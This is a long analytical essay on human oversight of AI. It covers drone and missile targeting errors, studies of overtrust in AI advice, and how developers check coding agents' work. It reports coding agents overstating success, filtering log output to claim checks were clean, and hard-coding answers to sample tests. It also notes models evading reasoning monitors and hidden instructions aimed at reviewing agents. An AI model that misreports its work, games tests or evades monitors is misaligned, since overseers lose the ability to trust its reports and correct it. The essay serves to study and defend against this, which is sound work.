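On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and the military had more than 60 pieces of intelligence suggesting that another attack was imminent. Romo (2021) reported for NPR that as many as six Reaper drones had followed the target, a white Toyota Corolla, for eight hours.

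The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the official review, whose full report is classified. Investigators interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. They concluded that those involved had believed the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of how they interpreted the intelligence and the car's movements, but that the car, its occupant and its contents posed no danger to American forces. The investigators found no violation of law. They blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

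The summary does not mention AI. People had live video for a whole working day and still got it wrong in two different ways.

The observers misread what they saw. An overhead camera can show where a car stops and who gets in, but not what the driver intends, and adding more overhead cameras will not change that. Watching for longer can make the misreading worse. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that observers start with odds of 1 to 50 that a car carries a bomb, then see it make ten ordinary stops. If they treat each stop as one and a half times as likely for a bomber as for anyone else, their odds rise to about 58 to 50, a probability of 54%. But if ordinary drivers make the same stops just as often, the video contains no evidence about the bomb, and the observers' estimate should still be 2%.

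CBS News reported that the footage showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in real time. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," said Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the review.

AI might have helped with the second failure. Software that draws a box around every person in a picture isn't affected by fatigue or by everyone else's focus on the car. It would have been much less useful against the first failure, because an AI that saw only the car's movements would have had no better evidence of what was inside.

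The review recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a reexamination of how forces check for civilians before a strike. One way to guard against confirmation bias could be to show the footage to someone who has not been told what is suspected and ask what they see.

Said warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from this one, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagreed, arguing that his own account raised profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The time pressure and the recent attack were unusual, but guessing a stranger's intentions from above is a more ordinary part of drone warfare, so a similar misreading could happen again without them.

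### Labels and ranked lists

When AI adds labels to live video, the operator can check each label against the picture, as long as the object is clear enough to recognise. If the AI labels a nearby tractor as a tank, an operator who can see the tractor may object. At a distance, the tractor may be only six grey pixels. The operator then has no independent evidence of what the object is, only the AI's label.

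Labels also direct the operator's attention. An operator who sees boxes around twelve objects will look at those twelve, and is more likely to miss a thirteenth that has no box. It is easy to let the operator switch the labels off and to keep the boxes from covering the objects they describe.

With a ranked list, the operator no longer watches the whole scene. Suppose a rescue team flies a drone over a forest to find a missing hiker, and its AI picks out 400 warm spots. Looking at each for half a minute would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The AI ranks the spots by how much they resemble a person, and the operator looks at the top 20 in ten minutes. If the hiker is among those 20, finding them sooner may save their life.

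If the hiker lies half under a fallen tree and the AI ranks him 150th, the operator will see 20 deer and rocks and learn only that the AI's best guesses were wrong. A random sample of 20 from the other 380 would include the hiker about 5% of the time. Over many searches, operators can use such samples to estimate how often the AI ranks a person too low to be shown, but the samples are unlikely to find this hiker. A clue that the AI did not have would help more. If the hiker's sister says he always camps by water, the operator can open the raw footage along the stream.

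In combat there may be no time to do this. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones while flying. If a drone's AI rapidly lists targets, including a mistagged civilian aircraft, the pilot might overlook the error in the rush. The pilot could in principle catch that error because the aircraft is on the list, but an omission can matter just as much. If the AI lists an armed truck but not the family beside it, the pilot may approve a correct identification and never learn about the family.

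### Random advice in simulated strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when an AI contradicts something they saw only briefly. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey aerial images for about two thirds of a second each. Each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried.

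A robot then gave its opinion. It said it could be wrong, but didn't reveal that its answers were random. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
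| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed at random, in half the rounds. When it agreed, people almost never changed their answers, so the loss of accuracy over all rounds was roughly half the loss shown in the table, or about 9 and 12 percentage points, which is still large for random advice.

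A humanlike robot was hardly more persuasive than a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Recording a first judgement before seeing the advice helps in other settings, but it did not keep these people from being swayed. Those who changed their answers to match the advice had been less sure of their first answers than those who kept them.

In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and given that belief it was reasonable to switch to its answer often. They could not discover that the belief was false, because they never learned which answers were right and could not look at the symbol again once it had gone. Holbrook and colleagues also say that their task does not resemble how militaries identify targets, and their participants were not soldiers.

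*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, who are training to become US Army officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The researchers then showed them advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and participants could change their answer.

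The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check all three features. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this, though their design cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They were right in 77% of practice rounds, while the public were right in 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

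The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds analyzed, this figure seems to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even those who already agreed with it. It is therefore a poor measure of how often people refuse good help.

The researchers set aside the harder rounds because one of the three features was hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by eye. Real operators often face this situation, with a poor picture and advice that might be right.

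### Guidance that works without the link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies fly small explosive drones by video. The pilot wears goggles and steers by the drone's camera until impact, if the link holds. The link often fails because jamming drowns out the signal or because hills or buildings block it as the drone descends, so the picture may break up when the pilot needs it most.

Final guidance by AI avoids this problem. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and locks onto it, and software on the drone then follows the vehicle and steers into it without a link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are broad wartime estimates, not results from a controlled test, but even half that gain would give soldiers a strong reason to want the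 software. A unit that needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine can also expose fewer of its own people.

Once a drone locks on to a target, the pilot may be unable to check the target again before impact. A drone that locks on to a truck of soldiers a kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to reach it. The pilot could confirm the target at lock-on, but if the soldiers then get out with their hands up, or an ambulance stops beside the truck, the pilot may not see it, and could not call off the drone without a link. The software might also lose the truck behind a tree and pick up a different vehicle on the other side.

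The success rate does not count strikes on misidentified vehicles as errors, because it measures whether the drone hit what it was following. If 2% of the vehicles pilots lock onto are civilian, and a last look would catch half of these, then about one in 100 hits would be on a civilian vehicle with the last look and two in 100 without it. But many manually flown drones never gave their pilots a usable last look, so the software removes fewer chances to catch an error than a comparison with perfect video would suggest.

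AI target recognition goes further, because the software proposes the target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* divides an attack into finding a target, fixing its exact position and status, tracking it, choosing a weapon, striking, and assessing the result, and treats the time this takes as a key measure. A person has already found and confirmed the target from the video when the AI only guides the final approach. If the AI also finds the target, the person confirms the AI's choice, perhaps in a few seconds. If the drone is allowed to choose a target itself after the link is lost, no person confirms that choice.

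That last case may already have happened. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Russian drone that reportedly selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on its own in July 2026, killing three people. The account is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it deserves some caution. Outsiders would also find it very hard to establish whether software chose the petrol station or a person had chosen it before launch.

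### An old record at Minab

A targeting error can occur long before a weapon is launched. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. The Trump administration first blamed Iran without offering evidence. By late March, the US said it was investigating, and the *Washington Post* had reported that the school was on an American target list.

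The weapon was reportedly a cruise missile, not a drone, so no operator would have been watching video of the school as the missile approached. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence about the site, which is next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. If that is right, it was a shared-source error, and neither a person nor an AI could have found it by checking the missile's coordinates against the target list. Only information newer than the list, such as a recent satellite image or a local source, could have shown them that the site was a school.

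AI's part in this is disputed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in a summer 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, that the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to help make targeting decisions. She also said it was still unclear whether AI had been involved at Minab, or what the cause was. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats the strike as part of a broader danger, that civilian harm becomes normal once militaries use such systems out of habit. That danger could be real even if AI played no part in the strike on the school.

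### How much human judgement is appropriate

American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, notes that a 2023 Defense Department directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase does not specify what they must be able to see or when they must be able to see it.

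There is a reasonable argument for that flexibility. A commander who has watched a stretch of sea for a day, and allows a weapon to attack only warships there in the next half hour, may exercise more judgement than an operator with three seconds to approve a target in a blurred picture. A rule that required a person to approve each shot individually would permit the operator's decision but forbid the commander's.

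Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, while AI does in seconds work that took hours or days. Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, drew the line between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it.

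The gain in speed is large. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which an American unit with 20 people and the Maven system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also note that people can do harm by ignoring a machine. By their account, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

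Critics answer that a person can make the final decision and still have no control. At a congressional commission's hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as Oliverio reported. She said the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. The staffing figures partly support her. If 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 once did, each has a hundredth as much time per target. That need not matter if the AI has taken over only clerical work, but it matters a great deal if some of the 2,000 used to look at the pictures.

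*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute and released in July 2026, illustrates the worry with a story. An unnamed military's algorithms scan satellite images of a town and flag 12 sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Other AI systems build on that flag through six stages, from data collection to the assessment after the strike. Airwars says the story is fictional and simplified, so it can show how an error might pass through these stages but is not evidence of how often that happens.

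Khlaaf, who worked on the project, told Democracy Now! that the chained systems pass their flaws on to one another. She is right that the errors accumulate. If four steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all four will be right only 66% of the time. A later step can correct an earlier one only if it has evidence of its own. Khlaaf gave an example from Gaza, which she credited to the Associated Press, in which a language model translating intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload". Someone caught the error, which is much easier with the Arabic original than with the translation alone.

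She also put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60%, which she compared to indiscriminate targeting. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which system and task she had in mind. A detector that is right about half of the objects it flags could be very useful for directing an analyst's attention but far too inaccurate for choosing targets.

Khlaaf's objection to Deptula's distinction between AI that advises and AI that decides is stronger. She considers the distinction superficial in practice, because people under pressure approve what the AI recommends without corroborating it. Whether they do so must vary from one command post to another, and a military could find out by recording which raw footage each approver opened, how old it was, and how long they looked at it before approving. Khlaaf's description fits an approver who typically opens nothing and takes four seconds,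 while one who regularly opens the live video and sends targets back is doing what Deptula has in mind.

There is little evidence so far about the results of AI-assisted strikes. The US has said that computer vision helped it find targets for one set of strikes, and it later acknowledged that they killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and says that no military had previously admitted civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes. The admission doesn't establish that the software made the mistake. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the AI was introduced. Civilian deaths can also rise because commanders order more strikes or strike more crowded places, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI was to blame. But it does count against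 the assumption that better detection will by itself make strikes safer for civilians.

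## Software agents: checking the work and not only the report

A developer who doubts an AI's account of a program can usually run the program, while a drone operator cannot fly out to check a doubtful picture. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose server kept failing because its database lacked some tables. A coding agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the server needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

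When the developer objected, the agent reread its code and found the fault. The instructions for creating the tables were in SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. The agent's code discarded any block of SQL that began with a comment, and every block did, so none of the instructions reached the database. The agent had made a real change of the right kind, so anyone who skimmed the change would probably have believed the report.

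A coding agent leaves behind several things that a reviewer can examine, and the agent does not write all of them.

| What the reviewer can examine | Who or what writes it | What it could show about the missing tables |
|---|---|---|
| Closing report | The agent | Only that the agent believed or claimed the tables would exist |
| Code changes | The agent writes the code, and version-control software lists what changed | The faulty lines, to someone who read them closely |
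| Tests and their results | People or the agent write the tests, and test software records the results | The fault, if a test looked for the tables in a real database |
| Action log | The software that runs the agent's commands records them and their output | Whether the agent had ever checked for the tables |
| Running program | Nobody writes it up; the reviewer watches what the program does | The missing-table errors |

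The agent's closing report is only its own account of the work. A passing test is a real measurement, but if the agent wrote the test, the agent also chose what to measure. The reviewer can observe the program's behavior independently by running it, but only under the conditions the reviewer tries.

### How often the reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it. An unfaithful claim is therefore not necessarily a lie, and it may be true by luck.

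To see how common such claims are, they drew 500 sessions at random and got 435 work reports from them. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and commands that came before it, and another checked the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%, and three or more in 57. The true share in this sample may be higher, because they could not settle every claim from the records. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers had agreed to log their sessions, and these early adopters may not be typical, so the figure could be quite different inside a company.

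To find out what goes wrong, the researchers classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real services and assured the user it would start; it hung on the next attempt |
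| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that production was healthy after a fix, but the healthy result belonged to the previous version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. The 69.3% is a share of the claims that users caught, so it doesn't measure how many reports overstate success. Users may also catch this kind of claim more easily than the others, since a program that doesn't work tends to fail when they use it.

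Much of the overstatement came from agents that had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the proposal that the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had certain indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but when a table already had a particular kind of key, the code stopped before adding the indexes. A reviewer who asked only whether the tests had passed would have missed both errors.

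After a challenge, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the time when the developer was reading or testing, so they understate how long the developer spent. They also cover only errors that somebody noticed.

Users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction 40% of the time, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the report.

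*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked claims of completion in a harder setting. The researchers asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents could test their work on sample cases. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on cases the coding agents had never seen.

In six of 42 final reports on agents built from scratch, the builder claimed a completion that its own records contradicted. The same was true of three of 19 reports on improving an existing agent. In four of the six reports on new agents, the builder vouched for a final version of the code that it had never run. One builder said its web-research agent was validated and all citations resolved. In the previous round's test feedback, that agent had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations.

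The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports of completed work and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. A reviewer with little time should therefore believe an agent that reports it has not finished, and spend the time checking claims of completion.

Nine in 61 is far below the 37% in SWE-chat, but Wang and colleagues counted only contradictions, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. The rest of the AgentSWE results give a better idea of the problem, because they show that a builder can truthfully report a score of 96 on the sample cases and still have delivered something useless. Eleven of the from-scratch projects ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the new ones. One of them recognised its two sample cases by phrases in the request and ran queries written specially for them. It failed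 all six new cases.

### Comparing the report with the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to automate this comparison. It receives the report and the earlier records, including the conversation, the commands and their output. It picks out the claims it can check, looks for evidence about each one, and gives a verdict with the passages it relied on. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the reader moves down. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the saved code loaded more items only when the reader pressed a button.

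The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims that they had already labelled, and compared it with the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Alarms on the 484 unfaithful claims | Alarms on the 1,872 faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra with the simple request | 289 | 78 |

The headline result is a macro-F1 of 93.06%. An F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that set off an alarm:

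F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. The macro-F1, which is the average of the two, is 93.06%. A manager who read that as the share of unfaithful claims caught would be too optimistic, because the tool missed 63 of 484, or about one in eight.

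This is still a large improvement on reading only the report. But the researchers based their labels on the same records that the tool read, so the score measures how well the tool agrees with careful people who have the log. If the log is wrong, the tool and the researchers will both be wrong.

FaithDetector looks for a mismatch between the agent's report and the log, so an agent that could edit both could remove the mismatch without doing the work, and the tool would pass a false report. The cases in the study don't suggest that any agent did this. But an agent can shape a log without editing it, because it chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to keep. One agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that the checker had gone through 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later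 check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

Training could make this worse. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents for passing an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it, much as an agent in training can learn to hide errors from a log. They cite a system that was trained to predict the output of software tools and learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

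A better report would at least make the reviewer's job easier. For the plugin that hung, Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test with the stand-in and said that nobody had yet checked startup with the real services. The user would then have known what to try.

### How developers review agents' work

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents.

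| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the diff, the list of changed lines | 56% |
| Rely on automated tests or continuous integration checks, which run whenever code changes | 38% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Use another AI tool to review the code | 12% |
| Agree that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents | 69% |
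| Often meet agents that claim completion while parts are missing or broken | 41% |

More of these developers read the code than rely on automated tests, even though most think that trying to read every line is bound to fail. Comparing the output with the requirements may include trying the program, so we can't tell from the survey how many look only at text. The sample was also not representative, and respondents may have described their habits as better than they are.

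The 20% figure is the most worrying because a command can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code, so somebody who inspects only the diff will never find out. Agents often ask permission before such actions, but people may not look at the requests. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Passi and Singh warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an approval prompt or a progress report may give only the appearance of supervision.

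In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Some took the shortcut of treating the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another read the agent's stated reasoning and closing summary and judged that "it did the right thing based on what it said". That check compares one AI report with another. In the database repair, the agent could have written in its plan, its reasoning and its summary that the tables would exist.

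Other developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One of them argued, reasonably, that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That condition is hard to meet, and it fails if the agent writes the tests and nobody examines them.

Some developers simply trusted the agent when they were unfamiliar with the subject. One gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed, but agreement justifies that confidence only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

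Dhanorkar and colleagues held these interviews in July and August 2025, when their participants mostly gave agents small tasks. One participant still read and approved every line. That is probably rarer now that agents produce more code at a time.

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt surveyed 171 agent users for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). Of these, 86% thought that the decision to release a change should rest wholly or mainly with a person, and 73% thought the same about deciding what counts as evidence that a change works. But they were evenly split on who should review the change for problems, with 36% favouring people, 36% favouring the agent and 28% favouring an equal share. Someone who delegates the review but keeps the decision needs another way to find out whether the software works.

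### Should agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that mandatory human review should end for most changes. He says agents can do everything that review is for, including finding faults, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge through a team, and do it faster and more cheaply. In his view, having agents write code while people review it is a dead end, because agents produce far more than people can read, so reviewers first delay changes and then approve them without properly checking. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person only if the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

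Much of this is convincing. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. He cites research at Microsoft concluding that reviews there did not find deep faults. An agent can read the whole project, its history and its tests, and it reads the last file as carefully as the first. A tired person who skims 2,000 changed lines adds very little, and the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues would mostly agree.

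The argument depends on the reviewing agent being independent, and Monperrus concedes that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. Shi and colleagues found that even models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. Monperrus suggests using several models and specialised reviewers for security. That should help, but a team would have to measure how much. He also acknowledges that somebody could hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it.

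Different models would still share a weakness if they only read the code. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the source code of every agent built from scratch, but did not run it. Excluding the weakest builder, the code averaged 44.2 for agents that scored zero in use and 45.8 for those that scored above zero. A capable model's grades, based on reading alone, therefore barely distinguished the programs that worked at all from those that didn't. The grades covered general qualities such as safety and maintainability, so a reviewer looking only for fatal faults might have done better.

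*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a healthcare practice's software, including its scheduling and payroll. She also had to depend on agents for review. Separate agents reviewed each change without seeing the conversation that produced it. They came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, and Ferris and Bonilla note that the reviewers could have shared its blind spots.

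The reported failures had a simpler cause: the checks did not observe what mattered. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but none verified that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran could not lower the score. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and disrupted the service by repeatedly trying to repair it.

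The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had specific failures recreated to see whether the tests would catch them.

Monitors can also fail because the model evades them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests where they were told to.

A tool that compares reports with logs would not flag half-hearted work that was reported accurately. It can also miss false claims, so anyone who relies on it should occasionally plant some to see whether it catches them.

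Monperrus is right that a person reading a diff is often a poor check, but an AI reading the same diff has no more evidence to go on. A reviewing agent becomes much more useful if it can start the program, query the database and report the results. A person may still know something that no agent has been told, such as what the customer meant or what happened on a certain night. Monperrus allows for this and would keep human oversight for changes that depend on requirements the agents cannot see.

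### A review plan for one database change

Suppose the cold store from the earlier examples is in Britain. Its database holds a reading from the wall probe for every minute of the past four years, about 2.1 million in all. The owner believes the times are in local time, which is an hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in summer. In July, the owner asks a coding agent to convert all the times to UTC. The agent reports that it has converted every reading and that all tests pass.

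This task is easy to get wrong because the hour from 01:00 to 01:59 happens twice when the clocks go back in October, so 120 readings share 60 timestamps. Code that treats them all as winter time will put the first 60 an hour late, which adds up to 240 readings with the wrong time over four years.

Before the agent begins, the owner writes acceptance tests and stores them where the agent cannot edit them. A reading from 14:00 in January should stay at 14:00, and one from 14:00 in July should move to 13:00. The two October hours should end up as two separate hours, and running the conversion a second time should change nothing. The owner first runs the tests on the unconverted data, where the July test should fail, and if it passes, the test is broken.

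These tests catch code that does nothing, like the repair that discarded its SQL, and the agent can't pass by weakening the tests. They miss whatever the owner didn't think of, so an owner who had forgotten about October would have approved the 240 errors. If the agent can read the tests, it may also write code that handles only those cases, so the owner should withhold a few dates from it, as Wang and colleagues did with their unseen cases.

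The next step is a run in a clean environment. The company's build system, which the agent does not control, takes the exact version of the code awaiting approval, restores last night's backup onto an empty machine, and runs the conversion and the tests there. This catches code that worked only because of a file on the agent's machine, and reports about a version that the agent later changed. Restoring the backup also shows that it is usable, which none of the healthcare practice's monitors did. The tests need the restored data because an empty database has no October records, so tests on it would miss problems with those records, just as tests on the wrong kind of table missed the absent indexes.

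But the clean machine has no probe connected to it. In the real cold store, the recording software will add another reading every minute, and unless someone has changed that software, it will keep using local time. The new readings would then be wrong even though the clean run passed.

Logs written by the platform record what happens when the conversion runs on the real database. The database server records every command, the account that sent it and the number of readings it changed, and the agent's account has no permission to edit that record. The owner can see whether the conversion ran once, twice or not at all, and whether it ran on the real database or a test copy. The log would also show a command that deleted another table, even if that command appeared nowhere in the code changes. But it can't show that a change was correct, so the 240 October readings would appear in it as successfully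 converted. An empty log also has to trigger an alarm, because otherwise the owner could mistake a stopped recorder for a night with no activity.

Finally, the day after the conversion, the owner logs in with a read-only account and types their own query instead of opening a summary page that the agent built. A random sample of 50 readings would have only about a 0.6% chance of including one of the 240 errors, so it is far better to count the readings in each hour. Every hour should have 60, apart from known breakdowns. The October mistake would show up as an hour with none followed by an hour with 120. If the recording software is still using local time, there will be an empty hour just after the conversion.

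The owner should also look up one event whose true time is known from outside the software. The night supervisor's notebook records that the door was open at 02:10 one night in July, with the air at −14 °C. The database should now show about −14 °C at 01:10 UTC. If it shows that temperature at 00:10 instead, the probe's clock had probably never switched to summer time, and the old readings were right. The agent, the acceptance tests and the clean run would all have missed this error because they relied on the owner's mistaken belief about the clock.

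The query won't reveal problems the owner doesn't think to ask about, such as new code that copies the readings to a stranger's server or contains a fault that will appear only next March. The platform's logs might show the copying if they cover network traffic. Somebody has to read the code to find the rest, and an AI reviewer from a different model family is probably the best choice, since it will read every line.

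## Keeping a source of evidence the AI does not control

The cold store's owner could check the database conversion because they still had their own login and the supervisor still kept a notebook. The company could easily lose either source, by closing the login to save a licence fee or by replacing the notebook with a form that the AI fills in. An owner who wants such sources to last has to plan to keep them.

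### Five design steps

The owner can start with independent checks on the few facts whose misreporting would do the most harm. In the cold store, an open door and broken machinery both do damage by warming the air, so one trustworthy temperature reading covers much of the risk from both. With a short list, the owner knowingly leaves other facts to the AI. People usually go wrong by choosing the facts that are easiest to measure, or those the AI most often gets wrong, even though those errors may be harmless.

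The next step is to give each chosen fact a source that shares as little as possible with the AI's. American regulators did this when they required a direct indication of whether certain reactor valves were open. A pilot who keeps a drone in sight has such a source without buying anything, but the cold store's owner has to buy a thermometer, calibrate it and put up with its false alarms. Independence usually fails because of a shared part that nobody noticed. If the thermometer's alarm runs off the same electrical circuit as the cooling machinery, one blown fuse will stop the cooling and silence the alarm.

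The AI should also be unable to alter the source or choose which parts of it the overseer sees. It can have a copy of the readings, as long as the originals reach the overseer by another route. This arrangement adds some inconvenience, such as a second display and a second password. Repairs and upgrades tend to remove the protection. A technician might give an AI agent administrator rights to fix a network fault and forget to revoke them, so the owner should trace the source again after every repair or upgrade.

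The overseer also needs time to consult the source. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An employer can work out beforehand whether there is enough time for checking. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can do at most 15 an hour, so with 60 cases an hour the employer needs four people or has to check only a quarter of the cases. Checking adds to the wage bill or slows the work. On busy days, it is usually the first thing people drop, because most skipped checks have no visible consequence.

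Finally, the organisation should name the person who acts when the source and the AI disagree, and say what happens in the meantime. In the cold store, the supervisor goes to look at the door, and no fish leaves until the supervisor has settled the matter, so false alarms will delay some deliveries. When this step fails, the usual reason is that the named person has no backing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

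Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from people who review many cases and can have the system redesigned. The cold store needs both, because a supervisor who can only correct single outputs may have to settle the same disagreement every night.

### What a clean audit shows

A separate source also lets the owner audit cases that nobody checked at the time. Suppose the owner picks *n* past cases at random, compares the AI's report with ground truth in each, and finds no errors. The AI's error rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of a clean audit is

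(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

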